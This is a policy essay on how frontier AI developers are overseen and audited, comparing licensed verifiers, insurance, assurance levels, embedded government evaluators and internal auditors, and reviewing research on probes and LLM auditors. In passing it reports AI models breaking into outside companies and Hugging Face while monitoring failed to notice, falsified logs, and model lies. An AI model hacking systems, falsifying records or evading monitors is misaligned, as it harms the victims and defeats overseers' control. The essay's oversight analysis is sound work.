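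Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 practitioners for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. The practitioners said they struggled to get attention in organizations built around product launches and had no simple measure of success to show their managers. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they relied on. Raising a concern was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups.

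Most of this matches what Lipsky described. Interviews are a good way to learn how such pressure operates, but they cannot establish how often it changes a decision, because practitioners remember the arguments they lost better than the problems they fixed quietly. In addition, most of the interviewees worked on ordinary commercial software, where the stakes were lower than they are now for frontier models.

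Frontier developers have since created formal safety roles, some of them senior. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the officer responsible for its safety framework. According to Brinsa, when METR published its November assessment, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster.

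A founder can get a chief executive's attention more easily than a middle manager can, which solves one of the problems Ali's interviewees described. But a founder is also about the least impartial inspector a company could choose from its staff. McCandlish's argument for the redactions may well be correct, but it is also the argument that someone with a stake in the company's lead would make. Without seeing the redacted material, outsiders cannot tell whether the argument is sound or merely self-interested.

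OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a panel of board members led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a release until the company addresses its concerns. In late 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's role part of their agreements with OpenAI over its restructuring. Kolter told the Associated Press that November that he could not say whether the panel had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. If it never has, outsiders cannot tell whether it saw no need to or was afraid to.

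Internal reviewers also have to notice a problem before anyone can overrule them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's post-mortem on the break-in, which found that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until about a week after the attack. It conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but added that this was clearer in hindsight. As with the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, a company's investigation of itself is more credible when it reports a failure than when it reports that all went well.

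Open dissent has been another source of evidence, though mostly from people who were leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a position to know and gave up a prominent job to say it, but he also joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon afterwards. His statement shows that a senior insider had lost a serious argument about priorities, but not that OpenAI released a model it should have held back.

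Staff who stay are harder to hear from, and they do not all agree. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's researchers told METR what was speeding up their work but did not agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A safety officer who relied on colleagues' impressions would have to discount them in the same way, without an outside team to suggest it.

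## Proposed designs for AI auditing

Evaluators worked inside frontier developers in 2026 with the developers' consent. Several proposals would make this arrangement mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The main designs differ in who chooses the enforcers and who can dismiss them.

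| Design | Who appoints the enforcer | Who pays | Who checks the work | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a list of license holders | The developer | The licensing agency | The developer, or the agency by revoking the license |
| Mandatory insurance | An insurer that the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, which pays for mistakes | The insurer, or the developer by changing insurers |
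| Private audits with assurance levels | The developer, on standard terms | Usually the developer | A proposed "auditor of auditors" | The developer, or the body that accredits auditors |
| Government evaluators inside companies | The government | Presumably taxpayers | Their agency | Their agency |
| Internal audit | The developer | The developer | The developer's board | The developer's board |

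### Private verifiers with a public license

Under the first design, a government sets the safety outcome it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether developers achieve it. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball calls his version "private governance". The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes their argument that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules go out of date. Hadfield and Ball argue that private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and that competition would push them to keep their methods current.

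Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's version into model legislation. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), he and Hadfield point out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies, and Anthropic found out months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records. A verifier with a right to those records might have found the break-ins sooner, though Anthropic had the records all along and missed the signs.

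The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would make IVOs compulsory for the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request. The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad report the way some New York employers apparently hid bad bias audits.

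The July text would probably also have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It counts any "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one dies or is injured, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it.

IVOs would have at least as much room for judgment as bank examiners have in rating management. They would have to decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would do $2 trillion in damage. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 percent expects $20 billion in harm a year and passes the developer, while one who puts it at 4 percent expects $80 billion and fails the developer. Nobody has data that could settle which of them is right.

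The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to record problems, but it may also lead them to list every weakness they can think of, much as accountants may use a warning about a client's survival as a disclaimer. The threat of revocation is less credible if there are only two or three IVOs, because revoking one license could leave a developer with nobody to hire.

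The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on third-party auditing, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan's November revision instead treats federal law as a minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. They consider the revision the least prescriptive of the three serious federal bills.

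Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. New York City also assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a consumer-protection agency, with poor results. Connecticut's officials will have far fewer organizations to oversee, but they will still need to know what a good evaluation looks like.

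One version of California's SB 813 offered developers a stronger reward, a shield from tort liability if they met an accredited private body's standards. An Institute for Law & AI essay describes the bill as having failed this session, but the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, announced that the governor signed it in September. The essay may predate the signing or refer to the version with the shield. A shield would make auditor shopping worse, because a certificate from a lenient auditor would protect the developer in court as much as one from an honest auditor.

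### The developer's choice of verifier

The institute objects mainly that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Ball compares private governance to bank supervision, but in the rotation studies a set schedule determined which examiners a bank got. The factory and Gujarat audits are closer comparisons, and both suggest that auditors are more lenient toward companies that pay them.

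The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. A wider group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and they could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. But a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year.

Fathom accepts part of the objection. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, but that a competitive market is better for voluntary verification. It leaves open whether there should be one independent verification organization (IVO) or several. A single IVO would end auditor shopping, but also the competition that is supposed to keep methods current. A regulator could avoid this tradeoff by licensing several IVOs and assigning them to developers. The IVOs could then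 compete for assignments on the accuracy of their past work, which is roughly what Gujarat's bonus rewarded.

Developers can also try to influence the law before any verifier starts work. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Stigler's theory is about this kind of influence, and better auditors would not counter it.

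### Insurance instead of verifiers

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. The peanut case gives this some support, since Nestlé, which risked its own losses, judged the supplier more strictly than the auditors paid by the supplier did.

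Insurers would first need to know what they are insuring, but according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Freedman and Hadfield think verification has to come first, because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk to work from. Insurers could hire the verifiers themselves, so the auditor's client would at least want an accurate answer.

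A bigger problem is that no insurer can cover the whole loss. Suppose a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The total expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $10 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save society an expected 20 times what it cost, but the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Insurance therefore probably suits smaller, more frequent harms better than the catastrophes that the federal bills mainly address.

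### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report also needs to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
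| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor at AAL-2 could conclude that a developer is reckless. But a developer could advertise "an AAL-2 audit" as though it were a good grade, and customers might believe it. Reports should therefore put the level next to the conclusion and the auditor's reservations.

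Even under AAL-2, a dishonest company could mislead its auditor. This is a serious limit because AI auditors often depend on logs that the developer supplies, whereas Gujarat's reform depended on auditors and back-checkers who could take their own samples from the chimney.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work under standard terms of engagement and disclose their financial ties. Cooling-off periods would prevent auditors from immediately joining a developer they had audited, and a developer's former employees from immediately auditing it. A body modeled on the US accounting regulator, the PCAOB, would hold auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, but their system does not depend on one. The evidence on assigned auditors suggests that changing how auditors are paid should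 come first.

Brundage's institute, AVERI, has a stake in the market it hopes to create. According to Kahn, its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, and it has received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers. AVERI has been open about its funding, as its own disclosure rule would require, but the employees' donations could raise questions if it audited their companies.

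### Government evaluators inside the companies

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer could not replace a government evaluator after a harsh finding. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and invites states to adopt stronger protections. California's November proposals also include independent monitors in AI labs.

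An evaluator who works at a company every day can notice things that a visitor would miss or find late, as METR's team did with the falsified logs at OpenAI. But daily contact also makes it easier for evaluators to trust the people they are checking, and New York's bank examiners deferred to the banks even though they had legal powers.

An evaluator checking whether someone altered a log mainly needs access, but one deciding whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" needs some distance from the people who want the model released. An agency could therefore have staff stationed at the developer collect the evidence and a separate team at headquarters decide what it means. The stationed staff would have to report their doubts as well as their conclusions.

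The government would also need enough staff to do the audits. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study how fast Anthropic's research was moving. An agency would need 12 or 13 people to sustain that effort all year at five developers, and that would cover only this one question. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to assess models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. But it suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

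Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release. According to 2024 figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), developers were releasing major models about every 110 days, or 16 weeks. If approval took 22 weeks, as it recently did for new buildings in England, a developer could have its next model ready before it received a decision on the previous one.

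### Internal auditors who report to the board

Gomez and colleagues examine internal auditors who work for the developer but report directly to its board instead of to the managers they review. Developers could set this up without waiting for a new law. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the company manages systemic risks adequately, but it lets the company decide who does the work. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because the chief auditor can see the most sensitive material and the specialists add some independence.

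They compare three subjects that the auditors could review:

| Subject | Typical question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behavior? | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Would monitoring detect misuse or theft? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and do concerns reach them? | Slowly | Low |

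An audit team short of time has reason to choose governance because it takes the least work to review and annoys the fewest engineers. Belgium's food inspectors chose easy checklists for similar reasons after their agency set targets. Gomez and colleagues recognize the value of combining all three subjects, but this takes the most work. A board could protect the harder work by setting aside time for it and not judging the team on the number of audits it completes.

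Internal auditors would probably see more than most outsiders, but the board controls what happens to their findings. They are protected from an angry product manager only if the board supports them, and they have no protection if the board itself wants the release. The public would learn little unless the company published the auditors' reports or a regulator could demand them. Internal auditors could still improve outside audits, for example by keeping records that a developer would otherwise have to assemble after an incident.

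### What more data can buy

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested when an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks. They varied each probe's size, how much of the audited model it could access and how many queries it could make. If two combinations produced equally accurate audits, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

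| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the gap in a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and computing power |
| Detect when a developer reports the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to internals, especially early layers |
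| Detect a language model's lies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one internal layer |

An auditor can measure a model's bias by querying it, without looking inside it. Suppose a model approves about half of the applicants in each of two groups. With 50 queries per group, the estimated gap in approval rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 200 per group, the standard error falls to 5 points.

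More queries help much less if the developer is swapping the answers, because the extra answers may also be false. The auditor then needs evidence the developer has not edited, just as the peanut plant's auditor needed results directly from the laboratory.

For detecting lies, access to one internal layer helped most, and more queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power still did. An auditor of a new frontier model would often have to detect such unfamiliar lies.

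The exchange rates will not carry over to frontier models. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, and the researchers knew the correct answers, which real auditors do not. Better probes might also need fewer resources. The experiment is more useful as a warning against a single access rule for every audit. A regulator could reasonably accept more queries in place of access to internals for a bias audit, but should be much more reluctant to do so for an audit meant to detect deception. Goyal and colleagues note that METR's investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model involved in the break-in at all.

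### Automated auditors under pressure

Software could ease the shortage of evaluators. It has no career to protect, but it might still change its judgments under pressure from people who do. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine AI models assisted an accountant with the audit of a fictional manufacturer. Each model estimated what an account balance should be. Then the accountant's boss, a colleague or the client's chief financial officer objected to the estimate without giving new evidence.

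In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. The client explained the difference with two payment plans worth $550,000 each but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. Wang used six such cases. Each model made 48 initial estimates and then received 15 different follow-up messages about each one, which produced 6,480 responses in total.

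No model significantly lowered its estimate when the client asked for a lower figure. Only two models, both with open weights, lowered theirs when the boss wanted a lower one. When models changed their estimates, they mostly raised them, and mostly for the boss or the colleague. The higher figures had no more evidence behind them, though they look safer because they make the client's accounts more cautious.

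Some messages also hinted at a reward for the accountant, with the client's finance chief mentioning a job opening or the boss mentioning a promotion. These hints made the models less likely to give in, and most models reported the matter to someone more senior. Nearly all did so when the hint came from the client, but only some when it came from the boss. Human auditors in earlier experiments were more accommodating. They tended to yield to superiors and, to some extent, to clients, and career and financial incentives mostly moved them toward the client's position.

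This is encouraging for the prediction about dependence, since an automated auditor may resist pressure that a person would not. But each model received only one short message, and accounting standards clearly specify how to treat an objection made without evidence. No such standard exists for "acceptable" AI risk, and Wang found that the models differed most where professional norms left room for judgment. A developer that could choose its automated auditor could also try several models and keep the most lenient one, without pressuring any of them.

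### When the auditor shares the auditee's model

An automated auditor can resist every kind of pressure and still miss what the audited system misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it checks will tend to fail in the same places. If each misses a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

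chance that both miss it = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an auditor and another checker each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.9, both miss 18.4 percent of faults, so adding the auditor lowers the share missed by only 1.6 percentage points.

Adding more auditors of the same kind does not help much either. A group of *n* auditors is worth

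*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Switching to another company's model may help less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.44.

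They also modeled a conventional internal audit that used a human team, a second AI agent from the same family as the audited agent, and the provider's logs. In the model, this audit found only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle have detected. That figure depends on assumptions, including that 90 percent of the AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent. The result is a reason to measure how often real auditors fail together, but it does not estimate that rate.

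Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade every audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the auditee, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three. METR's investigation at OpenAI, which relied on OpenAI's own model, would presumably score low on shared technology. The team still found the falsified logs, so an audit with a low grade can be useful, but the grade shows which findings people should recheck themselves. A person who repeats a check without using AI shares none of the model's components, though people and models may still miss the same faults.
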